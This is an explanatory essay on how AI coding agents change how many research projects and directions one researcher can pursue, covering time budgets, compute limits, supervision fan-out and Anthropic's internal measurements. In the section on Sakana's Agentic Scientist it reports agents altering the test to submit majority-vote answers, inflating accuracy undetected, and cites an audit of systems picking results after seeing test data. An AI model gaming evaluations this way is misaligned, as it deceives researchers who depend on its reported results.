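# Cheaper research execution with AI and the number of research directions one researcher can pursue

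## What research execution costs and how it limits the number of projects

Research execution is the work of carrying out a chosen study by writing the code, preparing the data, running the experiments or derivations, and producing results. The remaining work is judgement, which covers choosing the question, designing the study, checking the results and deciding what they mean. In computational fields execution has usually taken more hours than judgement, and researchers with enough money hired other people to do much of it. By 2026 they could also use coding agents, which are AI systems that write code, run it, read the output and revise the code over many steps with little supervision. These agents now finish in minutes or hours some jobs that used to take a student days or weeks.

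Cheaper execution might let one researcher pursue more research directions. A direction is a line of inquiry with its own question, and it can include one or more projects, each a single study intended to produce its own result, usually a paper. How many more directions a researcher can pursue depends on what limited the number before. If researchers had more good ideas than they had the labor to test, they faced an implementation bottleneck, and AI agents should allow many more projects. If something else was nearly as scarce as that labor, the increase will be smaller. Machine learning is a good field in which to study this effect because almost all of its execution happens on computers.

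### One project from question to paper

A doctoral student might suspect that a language model could process long documents with less computation if it related each word to only some of the other words, a method called sparse attention. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) used a similar task in interviews with eight AI researchers for the research institute Epoch AI. Their descriptions of their work give a fair idea of what the student would have to do.

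The student first frames the question by deciding which documents it covers, how large a saving would matter, and what result would count against the idea. The student then reads to find out whether somebody has already tried the idea and which methods it has to beat. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed how much depends on planning, though planning itself seems to take little time. Next, the student writes code to swap the new component into an existing model, load data, and measure speed and accuracy. The code rarely works at first, and one interviewee estimated that a fairly complex method takes five rounds of debugging.

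To interpret the result, the student needs baselines, which are existing methods run under the same conditions, and may have to rebuild some whose inventors never released the code. The training runs come next. Someone has to reserve processors, submit the jobs, notice when one crashes and restart it; one interviewee kept a detailed spreadsheet for this. During analysis, the student turns the output into tables and plots and judges whether the idea worked. Checking means finding out whether a bug or a lucky random start produced the gain. Finally, the student writes the paper.

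Execution covers coding, baselines, runs and the mechanical half of analysis, while judgement covers framing, interpretation and checking. Reading and writing involve both. The share of time spent on each varies a great deal. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a shorter account of the same interviews, quotes one researcher who spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention and another who thought automating such a task would save only hours or days in a project of many months.

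Before AI agents, an adviser often supplied the idea and a doctoral student, assistant or engineer carried it out. Owen's more senior interviewees spent less time on engineering as they moved into managing the people who did it. Researchers do seem to publish more when they have junior staff. According to Physics World, university faculty in fields where group work is the norm averaged 0.74 papers a year without junior staff and another 1.92 with them. In other fields the figures were 0.78 and 1.05. This gap is roughly what one would expect if execution had been limiting output, but it does not isolate the effect of execution because junior staff also contribute ideas.

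Published projects also take a long time. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 first authors of papers on large general-purpose AI models. The median project lasted 123 days and had four contributors. Those are calendar days, and researchers probably spent many of them on other things or waiting for a machine.

Much of the execution has since become quick and cheap. The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel writes in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* (2026) that language models can now handle experiment code, baselines, job monitoring, debugging and analysis. In *rTaste* (2026), a test of AI agents' research judgement, an agent took a median of 12 minutes to implement a small machine-learning experiment. When a single agent proposed the experiments, it cost $15.31 on average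 to propose, implement and rerun five of them.

The time saved varies by task, however. In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026), a study of methods for turning X-ray scans into images, an agent wrote all the code. Implementing and comparing 26 reconstruction methods took the human supervisor only hours. Getting the scanner geometry right took many supervised rounds and required the most human effort.

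Execution may also be hard to separate from judgement. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, hold that mechanical work fills most of a researcher's hours, though they offer no time measurements, and add that researchers have traditionally built up their intuition by doing it. One of Owen's interviewees made the same objection more sharply, saying that in work nobody has done before, you learn which decisions the code contains by writing it yourself, and you need to remember them when something goes wrong. A researcher who skips the coding may later spend part of the time saved on checking.

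### Four ways to count projects

"More research" can mean starting more projects, running more at once, finishing more, or doing more projects that differ in content. People easily confuse these, and one can increase without the others increasing.

Starting a project now takes little more than an idea and an instruction to an agent. Even before agents, much of what researchers started was never published. Hao and colleagues could compare published and self-reported processor counts for 140 papers, and for 65 of them the first author reported using more processors than the paper stated. Respondents suggested that some of the difference came from experiments they had left out of the papers. If agents mainly help people try and discard ideas faster, the number of projects started will rise while the number of papers stays level. That could still be a gain, since the published papers may rest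 on better ideas.

The number of projects a researcher has open depends on how fast projects end as well as how fast they start. A researcher who starts six a month and finishes four will have twelve more open after half a year, and so is falling behind despite looking very productive on any given day. Projects run side by side also compete for the researcher's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one human, where each question to the human uses up attention the other agents may need. A policy that penalizes agents for using that attention outperforms one that ignores the congestion, by a margin that grows with the number of tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of over sixty tasks in AI research, criticizes the benchmarks behind many AI forecasts on related grounds, because fine-tuning one small model is a different job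 from coordinating five projects at the same time.

Finished projects are the easiest to count because papers have dates and authors, but they only partly reflect gains at earlier stages of research. The share of a gain at one stage that shows up in finished output is called the pass-through, and the best measurements of it come from software firms.

Distinctness is the hardest to measure and the closest to the original question. Suppose the student with the sparse-attention idea uses an agent to test it on ten kinds of document and writes ten papers. Those are ten projects but, by most definitions, one research direction. Agents especially reduce the effort of making small variations on existing code, so the number of projects can grow much faster than the number of directions.

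### A time budget

Some simple arithmetic shows how much cheaper execution can do. Let *T* be the hours a researcher has for research in a month, *e* the hours of execution a project takes from that researcher, and *s* the hours of judgement. The number of projects the researcher can finish in a month is then

N = T / (e + s)

With T = 160, e = 60 and s = 20, each project takes 80 hours and the researcher finishes two a month. (These would be small studies. A typical project in the survey by Hao and colleagues must have taken far longer, but only the proportions matter here.) If an agent cuts execution to 6 hours, roughly the time needed to give instructions and check progress, each project takes 26 hours. The researcher then finishes about six a month, so a tenfold cut in execution time triples the output.

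If execution took no time, the researcher would finish at most eight projects a month, because each one would still need 20 hours of judgement. The largest possible gain depends only on the share of project time that execution originally took. Here that share was three quarters, so the number of projects could at most quadruple. If it had been half, the number could at most have doubled. Once execution is down to 6 hours per project, reducing it further adds few projects. Halving it again would bring the monthly total to about seven, while halving judgement time instead would bring it to ten.

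Judgement time could just as well go up, because a researcher who did not write the code has to check whether it works correctly. If checking adds ten hours per project, the total rises to 36 hours and the number of projects finished falls from about six to about four. Checking would have to add 54 hours per project to eliminate the gain.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this trade-off more carefully. It adds up the effort of using the AI, the effort of checking its output, and the expected effort of repair, which is the chance that the AI erred, times the chance that the check catches the error, times the effort of redoing the task by hand. With the numbers above (6 hours of instruction, 10 hours of checking, a check that catches every error, and 60 hours to redo the work), a researcher can complete about 4.2 projects a month if the AI's error rate is 3%, and about 3.4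 if it is 18%. Those rates come from *rTaste*, whose auditors judged 3% of the small experiments implemented by one AI model, and 18% of those implemented by another, to be unsound. In practice a researcher would probably send a failed job back to the agent, which takes less effort than redoing it by hand, so both estimates are probably low.

The budget assumes 160 hours a month for research, which few academics have. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) describe faculty who teach, sit on committees, write grant proposals and administer grants, and they name time as a scarce resource alongside money. With 40 hours a month, the same saving takes a researcher from half a project to one and a half. The proportional gain is the same, but agents add more projects for researchers who already had more time. The formula also holds project size fixed, although researchers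 may prefer to use the saved time on larger projects, a choice that economists have modelled with working papers.

### The compute limit

Agents do not supply the processor time that training and testing AI models consumes, which researchers call compute. It sets a second limit:

N ≤ G / g

where *G* is the researcher's monthly budget in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) and *g* is what each project needs. With 2,000 GPU-hours and 500 per project the ceiling is four, however cheap the code becomes. Before agents, the researcher in the example finished two projects a month and left half the compute budget unused. After them, time would allow six and the processors allow four. Once execution falls below 20 hours per project, any further saving leaves the count where it is.

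A budget of 2,000 GPU-hours is enough to run four GPUs nonstop for about three weeks, which is generous by the standards of many universities. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academic researchers and found that a typical one could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some reported waiting two or three days for access, and longer near deadlines, while 85% had no budget for renting processors from cloud companies. The sample was small and the survey dates from April 2024, though Allen and Taufer still relied on it in November 2026. Access is also very unequal. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers on language processing and found that reported processor capability was concentrated in a small group.

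The compute a project needs varies even more than the budget. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that training a language model with a billion parameters, small by present standards, takes 18 days on four high-end GPUs, or 1,728 GPU-hours. That one run would use nearly the whole monthly budget. The agent in the CT reconstruction study used roughly 134 GPU-hours for about 1,100 iterations, so the same budget would cover 14 such projects, more than the researcher has time for. Cheaper execution should therefore help most when experiments are small. The AI researchers interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected the same, because small experiments mostly require coding time. Some researchers would probably also move to questions that need little compute, which would raise the number of projects but narrow their range.

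### More ideas tried, or a queue for checking

People who expect a large increase in projects often appeal to the Jevons paradox. As Newport recounts in *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox*, the economist William Stanley Jevons predicted that more efficient steam engines would raise coal consumption because people would find more uses for steam power, and consumption did rise. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, applied the idea to office work in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. Levie expects most future AI use to go to things workers do not do today, including software projects that nobody would otherwise have started.

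In *Five Thoughts on Agentic Research*, the economist Kinsella reports that an agent took about three hours to reproduce a macroeconomic model that had taken the original team 18 months. Reproducing a known result is easier than finding a new one, but the time needed to try things had clearly fallen sharply. Kinsella concludes that a researcher with many assistants will test "way, way more ideas", with the time saved going into launching more agents.

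Strictly, the paradox requires total use of the cheaper resource to rise. In the time budget, the researcher's own execution hours fall from 120 a month to about 37, even as the number of finished projects triples. Kinsella's claim is strongest for the agents' work and for the number of ideas somebody tries for an afternoon and drops, since both can grow without any such limit.

Others expect the limit to move to validation, the work of finding out whether a result is true. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) uses Karl Popper's terms to argue that agents can produce many conjectures at little cost, while refuting them stays slow and expensive. In one of its examples, an AI agent proposed three existing drugs for liver scarring and the Stanford researcher Gary Peltz chose two. Two of the agent's drugs worked and neither of Peltz's did, but finding that out required assays on live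 human liver cells. Google DeepMind treats mathematics and computer science as partial exceptions, because a computer can do much of the checking there. Machine learning shares some of that advantage, because a second training run can test the first if there is compute for it and someone to read the result.

Iyer offers a third opinion in *Does AI speed up research?*, arguing that the main constraint is still research taste, the sense of which questions are worth asking, and that AI therefore speeds up assistants more than senior researchers. Kinsella likewise found agents useless for refining a question. But the agents in *rTaste* proposed their own experiments, and agents working alone produced about 13 sound, valuable and new ones per $100 spent. Choosing what to test may therefore be taking researchers less time too, at least for small experiments, in which case *s* will fall below 20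 hours.

Both arguments could be right, because the Jevons argument is mainly about how many projects are started and the validation argument is about how many are finished and found correct. Counting papers will not settle the question, because a researcher can always get past the validation limit by not checking results. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that many will. When automation is cheap and verification is expensive, people are under pressure to use output without verifying it, and errors accumulate unnoticed. In the time budget, someone who spends 6 hours directing an agent and none on judgement can produce 26 papers a month.

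## Machine-learning researchers who hand experiments to coding agents

On March 6, 2026, Raffel wrote a blog post while a preview version of Google's Gemini Flash 3 ran experiments in the background. Raffel had given the model a basic description of the experiments and pointed it to some documentation, and it had written and debugged the scripts and launched the jobs. This took the model fifteen minutes and cost less than a dollar. Raffel estimated that the same work would have taken Raffel or a student a day or two.

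Those fifteen minutes cannot cover the whole experiment, because the jobs were still running when Raffel wrote the post. The analysis, plots and follow-up experiments remained, and Raffel planned to hand those to the model too. Raffel also wrote almost nothing about checking the scripts. A researcher who spent two hours reading them would still save most of a day, but the time saved would depend much more on how long the reading took than on the model's speed.

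Raffel would like researchers to use the time they save to make more attempts, not to publish more papers. Most projects end with results that are promising but not groundbreaking, and a researcher who has spent a year on one understandably wants to publish it. A project that took much less time is easier to drop. If one project in ten turns out really well, finishing four a year instead of one cuts the average wait for such a project from ten years to two and a half. Raffel hopes the field could then expect more of each paper, though not soon. Prospective students already send Raffel drafts that, Raffel would bet, a language model produced entirely, including the idea, code, experiments and text.

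Another machine-learning researcher, who worked on the coding abilities of Google's PaLM 2 model, describes a similar habit in an undated post, *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*. The researcher gives each new model a link to an old workshop paper on evolving 3D shapes, asks it to re-implement the paper, and does other work while it runs. The original code is only about 500 lines long, but the models of the time got lost debugging the wrong things or made up assumptions to get around a failure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions, and run more experiments than before.

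These are anecdotes, and the last comes from a company that sells the agents. Neither researcher says how many projects they now have open. But their accounts show that people hand over whole experiments and work on something else in the meantime, as they would have to do to pursue several directions at once.

### How a delegated experiment runs

Raffel gave short instructions, and the model filled in the rest. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Sakana AI that makes the intermediate steps explicit. The system coordinates several coding agents, each with a limited job. Suppose the student who wants to test sparse attention on long documents uses this system.

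The student writes a brief, and a design agent turns it into an experimental design with a method, a compute budget and rules for scoring. A second agent reviews and repairs the design. A drafting agent then writes a simple starting program and two scoring programs. The system uses one scoring program to rank attempts during the search. It saves the other, which runs on different data, for the end, because a program can get better at one test without getting better at the task.

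Next, an ideation agent reads the record of earlier attempts. It is not allowed to run experiments or change code. It must write a hypothesis that a result could refute, an ordered plan, and a rubric, which is a checklist of conditions the finished code must meet. For the student, the hypothesis might be that the model can ignore most distant words without losing accuracy, and the rubric might forbid shortening the documents.

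An execution agent carries out the plan in a sandbox, an isolated workspace where its mistakes cannot damage anything else. It edits the code, runs it and checks the result until its budget runs out. The plan is complete when every item on the rubric is met, but the new program replaces the previous best only if it works correctly and scores higher. A plan can therefore be completed without improving on the previous best, and the system records that failure for later attempts. Several workers go through this cycle in parallel and share their conclusions after each round.

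*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) prints similar instructions for another research system's experiment-running agent. The agent must keep to the given direction of each idea but makes the engineering decisions itself. If an idea does badly after a good-faith attempt, the agent must report that as the finding.

Once the search ends, The Agentic Scientist compares the best program with the starting program and proposes baselines and ablations. An ablation removes one component to see whether the gain disappears. A separate agent rejects any proposal that changes more than one thing. A writing agent then drafts the paper and a map linking each claim to its supporting files, and an audit agent checks for numbers and conclusions that the data do not support. The writing agent revises the paper until it passes the audit or no rounds remain.

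### What the system produced

The Sakana researchers first used a development version of their system as an assistant to help extend error diffusion, an old way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. People chose the direction, the benchmarks and the first rubrics. The system proposed and ran variants, made the plots, and extended the method from distinguishing two classes to distinguishing many. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the resulting paper as a talk, with one reviewer strongly in favor, one weakly in favor and one weakly against.

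People did a lot of work between the system's draft and the conference. They checked whether the code tested the stated hypotheses and whether the tables matched the code's output. They changed a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one to say that it performs on par. They also looked up every reference and removed several that did not support the sentences where they were cited. Before submission, they added 664 words to a draft of about 3,800 and deleted 405. They added another 1,329 after the reviews. Word counts probably understate the effort, because checking a number takes time even when it is right and the text stays the same.

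The system also worked alone. In one case it started from Doc-to-LoRA, a published method that turns a document into a small set of extra weights for a language model, so that the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. Long documents produce several sets of weights that interfere with each other. The system found that choosing among them according to the question raised accuracy on a synthetic retrieval test to 90.8%, and two smaller changes raised it to 98.0%. Architecture redesigns had never exceeded 51.7%. In another case the system designed an optimization algorithm that matched or beat CMA-ES, a standard algorithm, on five of seven robot-control tasks not used in the search.

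A better score does not always mean a new research direction. In a third case, the system improved a program for training a language model on mathematics problems, raising the model's test accuracy from 47.8% to as much as 68.0%. The gain came from tuning and from reimplementing and combining techniques that other researchers had already published.

Lange and colleagues also ran 70 campaigns, each from a prepared task to a finished manuscript, across five tasks and 14 combinations of model and agent software. An AI reviewer tended to rate manuscripts from newer models higher, while the agent software made little consistent difference. Within a task, campaigns with better numerical results also tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.44). Such ratings need caution, because automated reviewers rated papers from Agent Laboratory, an earlier research system, 2.3 points higher on average than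 human reviewers did, according to The Decoder's *AI agents team up in Agent Laboratory to speed scientific research*.

On the mathematics training task, two agents working on the same question matched the best score of one agent in less than half the time, but four did no better than two. Lange and colleagues suspect that larger groups converge on similar small improvements. Letting agents share what they had learned sped up the search, though the difference in final scores was not statistically significant. This evidence is weak because it comes from one task with three runs per setting. If the pattern holds more widely, a researcher with spare agents would do better to put them on another question than to add them to the same one.

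### Where it failed

Lange and colleagues built the system because they think fully autonomous agents explore too narrow a range of ideas and settle for whichever small change raises the score next. At worst, such an agent only tunes the settings of an existing program. Their own system still had a similar problem. With one combination of model and software, the agents in two of three runs changed the program to generate several answers to each test problem and submit the most common one, instead of generating just one. This raised the measured accuracy without improving the training.

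The task was to develop a better training algorithm, but its description did not prohibit changing the test. Neither the scoring program nor the rubric detected the change, and the researchers found it only when they checked the runs by hand. A rubric can catch only violations that somebody anticipated, so writing it well and auditing the runs afterwards become a large part of the researcher's job.

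The first step, writing the task from a brief, is also unreliable. The system can do this for simple problems but may fail on larger ones, and people prepared all five tasks in the 70-campaign comparison. The system also runs an explicit literature search only when it writes the paper, although the agents often look things up on the web earlier, so a campaign could spend its whole budget on an idea that somebody has already published.

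Lange and colleagues conclude that autonomous campaigns can "cheaply screen many directions" and that people should then turn the most promising ones into verified contributions. Following this approach, they submitted only the error diffusion paper for outside review and kept the other manuscripts as internal tests. They did so partly to spare reviewers, so the proportion submitted doesn't indicate how many of the others were good. It does show that researchers can start far more projects than they are willing to vouch for.

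### The price of a run

Raffel's dollar covered the model's work but not the processors that ran the jobs, which can cost more in a full campaign. Each of the 70 campaigns had 20 rounds. Of the four tasks that needed graphics processors, the smallest allowed two H100s (Nvidia data-center processors) for an hour per round, or up to 40 GPU-hours per campaign. The largest allowed four H100s for three hours per round, or up to 240 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, a campaign costs up to $120 on the smallest task and up to $720 on the largest, before model fees, baselines and ablations. The monthly budget of 2,000 GPU-hours from the earlier example would cover 50 campaigns on the smallest task or eight on the largest. The fifth task, on choosing settings for other programs, needed only eight ordinary processor cores for half an hour per round.

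Fees also vary between models. On the mathematics training task, Kimi K3 scored similarly to Claude Opus 4.7 for about a quarter of the fees. The Decoder reported that producing a whole paper with Agent Laboratory and GPT-4o cost $2.33 in 2025, but that figure is no longer a guide to current costs.

At these prices, a well-funded researcher could start dozens of experiments in a week, but it is harder to say how many one person can supervise.

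### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers worked on this question long before coding agents existed. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), define fan-out as the number of robots one person can control at the same time, and they estimate it as

FO = AT / IT

Here *AT* is activity time, the average time a robot makes useful progress after a command, and *IT* is interaction time, the time a person must spend on the robot before it can continue. A car needs steering almost all the time, so nobody can drive two at once. A factory robot that runs for months after a day of setup has a very high fan-out.

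If each agent works for 105 minutes and then needs 15 minutes from its supervisor, the supervisor can keep seven agents working (105 / 15 = 7) while attending to an eighth. In an experiment, an agent's working time includes the training run as well as the coding, so an agent that writes its scripts in minutes may not need anybody for hours.

More checking lowers the number quickly, as the first three rows below show.

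| Agent's activity time | Supervisor's time per job | Agents working at once | Jobs in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 minutes | 15 minutes | 7 | 32 |
| 105 minutes | 30 minutes | 3.5 | 16 |
| 105 minutes | 45 minutes | 2.3 | about 11 |
| 35 minutes | 15 minutes | 2.3 | 32 |

The last row shows that a researcher running few agents may get as much done as one running many. If agents become three times as fast, the supervisor can keep only two or three busy but still handles as many jobs a day as before. The number of jobs depends only on the supervisor's time per job, provided enough agents are always waiting. Someone who reports running ten agents at once may therefore have slow ones. A job is usually one experiment, so a project will need many jobs.

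Olsen and Wood tested the formula with simulated robots that searched mazes. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes, each with 18 robots. When the robots stopped at every obstacle, people kept an average of 1.5 of them moving. With robots that could plan a short route around obstacles, the average was 5.1. Activity time rose in about the same proportion, as the formula predicts. Easier mazes raised the average for the planning robots to 9.1, while a smaller screen that forced people to scroll cut it from 5.1 to 4.0.

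The formula also failed when Olsen and Wood first used the time a robot could run untouched, because people left the robots alone for less time than that. People did not trust the robots, so they stepped in early and set shorter goals than the robots could have reached. A researcher who splits a 105-minute job into half-hour pieces to look at each one reduces the fan-out in the same way, from 7 to 2.

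Interaction time probably also grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what that robot was doing, working out what to do next, and giving the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots or when their situations differ more. If every additional agent added one minute to each interaction, the fan-out in the example would fall from 7 to about 5.4. Agents working on unrelated research questions would presumably add more, since the supervisor has to recall different literature and different doubts each time. Ten agents should therefore be easier to supervise if they all work on the same question than if each works on a different one.

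In practice, most people supervise few agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that a little over 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point in a week. Codex users are not all researchers, and many may not have three jobs worth running. Olsen and Wood saw a similar limit when too little of a maze was left to search to keep all the robots useful. Expertise also seems to matter. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while the model made most of the decisions about how to do it. The model did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject, so an expert should be able to leave an agent alone for longer.

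### What checking still takes

A researcher supervising an agent will take much longer to find a script that runs to the end and gives the wrong number than one that crashes, because a crash is obvious. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, measured both kinds of failure on 40 tasks in statistics and econometrics. They compared a chatbot, which writes a script once, with an agent that can run the script, revise it and decide when to stop. Across six models, success rose from 84% with the chatbot to 97% with the agent. Another version of the paper, which covers only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, reports a rise from 79% to 97%.

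The agent removed almost all the failures in which the script crashed or left out a result, but only about half of the silent ones, in which it returned a wrong value, so most of the remaining failures are silent. This makes sense, since the agent can see from an error message that something needs fixing, but has no such signal when a wrong coefficient looks plausible. The agent's runs cost 3.4 times as much as the chatbot's, though an additional correct answer cost at most $1.13.

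Even a 3% failure rate can matter, because a study rarely consists of one script. If 2% of scripts fail silently and the errors are independent, a project with 20 scripts has about a one in three chance of containing at least one wrong value. Galiani and colleagues could spot the wrong values because they knew the right answers, but a researcher working on a new question doesn't know them.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on an OpenAI research plan. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed more scientific expertise. These figures leave out checking done without typing a message, such as reading the code or redoing a calculation, and over half of the messages concerned reading and writing.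 They are therefore at best a rough guide to how often researchers step in on delegated experiments. If one job in three needed another half hour of the supervisor's attention, the average interaction in the fan-out example would rise from 15 to 25 minutes and the number of agents would fall from 7 to about 4.

OpenAI also surveyed 251 of these scientists. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that they estimated research coding would take almost three times as long without AI. About 45% said the time they spend checking or correcting answers limits the tool's value. All of them had signed up for the plan, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

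Scientists seem to consider how much checking a task will need when they decide whether to delegate it. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyzed 207,000 research sessions with the company's model Claude. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used Claude most where it already performed well, not on the problems they called hardest. That would be a sensible way to keep interaction time low, but it would also steer the additional projects toward work that AI already does well. The number of projects could then rise without much progress on the questions that researchers most want to answer.

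*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google survey, asked over 600 scientists about their use of AI. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time into more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output. The growing backlog suggests that making experiments easier to run isn't enough to clear the work, but the survey includes disciplines where testing an idea takes a laboratory. For a machine-learning researcher with enough processors, the backlog may consist mostly of results that nobody has read yet.

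Agents could do some of that reading. Raffel notes that reviewers of machine-learning papers rarely have time to rebuild a method or rerun an experiment, and suspects that a coding agent could do a reasonable job of both from the submitted PDF. That would catch irreproducible results. It might well miss a problem like the altered mathematics test, because rerunning the same program gives the same inflated score. Lange and colleagues cite an audit which found that two open-source AI research systems had, among other faults, picked results after seeing the test data. An AI auditor found such faults far more reliably with the logs and code than with the paper alone.

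## Anthropic's measurements of AI in its own research

Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to a securities filing summarized in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) puts the March share at 1%, so nearly all of the rise happened between March and August.

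AI "leads" work, on a scale from Epoch AI, when a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the work (杨, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*). If the student with the sparse-attention idea asked Claude to find out whether a model can ignore distant words, and then only followed its progress, Claude would be leading. Over 90% of the work had reached at least the level below, where the AI "collaborates", and none was fully autonomous. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes leading as making more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research takes, but under the definition 杨 gives, the person may still have chosen every question.

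The 26% figure is Anthropic's own, from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data so they can monitor such measures.

None of the figures counts research directions per person. The share of projects that Claude leads would be 25% both for a researcher with one such project out of four and for a researcher with ten out of forty. Code per engineer is measured per person, but it rises whether the extra code goes into ten new questions or one larger experiment. The number of agents doesn't measure research directions either. According to Reuters, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, but Wheatley notes that an agent can hand dozens of tasks to sub-agents, so one experiment may account for many of them. Anthropic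 also screens every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000, but this screening is for safety and doesn't check whether an experiment's result is right.

Estimates of how fast the research moves are more relevant, and they are far below the code figure of 45. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. In November, AP (2026) reported on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The analysis found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The two statements use different comparisons, so both can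 be true. METR had unusual access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The code figure covers a longer period than METR's, but most of the growth in code still does not seem to have led to faster progress.

### What Anthropic's staff said in 2025

In August 2025, when its best models were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic asked its staff more directly about new work. It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and examined usage data from its coding agent, then published the results that December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). The numbers are now out of date, but the questions were more closely related to how many research directions one researcher can pursue.

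Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so multiplying the two averages puts the new work at about 16% of the total. This figure is rough because the survey offered only bands of 20 percentage points, which put people with no new work in the same band as people with 19%.

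Some of this new work was exploration that would not have been worth doing by hand. The rest included scaling up projects, writing documentation and tests, and building dashboards and other conveniences. In the usage data, 8.6% of the coding agent's tasks were small repairs that people would usually put off. One researcher described running many copies of Claude at once, each exploring a different approach, and compared this to having "a million horses" instead of a faster car. But the copies all worked on the same problem, so their work counts as many experiments in one research direction.

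People also worked outside their specialty. Back-end engineers built user interfaces, researchers made visualizations, and security staff used Claude to analyze unfamiliar code. This could open new directions for someone who previously needed a collaborator with the missing skill, but most of the examples sound like new kinds of task within existing projects.

Survey respondents reported getting 50% more done on average, but Anthropic could not tell whether they spent the time they saved on more engineering, on checking Claude's output or on something other than work. Some people spent more time on a task with Claude than without it, because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

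### Does research taste stay scarce?

The people Anthropic interviewed kept high-level design and anything that needed "taste" for themselves. If taste stays scarce, as Iyer argues, easier execution will add research directions only as long as a researcher has good questions left to ask.

Anthropic showed Claude real research sessions up to the point just before a researcher took a wrong turn, and asked it for the next step. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Mythos Preview picked a better step than the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* dates the newer result to April 2026. The researcher had gone wrong in every one of these sessions, so outperforming the researcher was easier than it would be in typical sessions. Anthropic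 cautioned that Claude had not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested more carefully how well models design experiments and interpret the results once somebody has set the problem. Their benchmark has eight open-ended machine-learning tasks, which they keep secret so that models cannot train on them. They published one other task, which is not part of the benchmark. In it, a model must choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on them predicts good text as well as possible in all nine.

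The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words because it cannot write or run experiment code. A fixed agent called the Coder writes the code, runs it on a single H100 processor and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model cannot score higher by being a better programmer. The Researcher reads the report and a validation score, then designs the next experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of processor use or 120 hours of elapsed time, and the final score comes from test data that the Researcher never sees.

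For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the field. The best expert attempt on each task became the baseline. The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares the processor time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

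Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on only the other seven hardly changes the result. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert's run cost $9,123. Most of the difference is salary for about 75 hours of the expert's time, which Jaffe and Sherburn count at $119 an hour. The expert could have spent those hours on another question.

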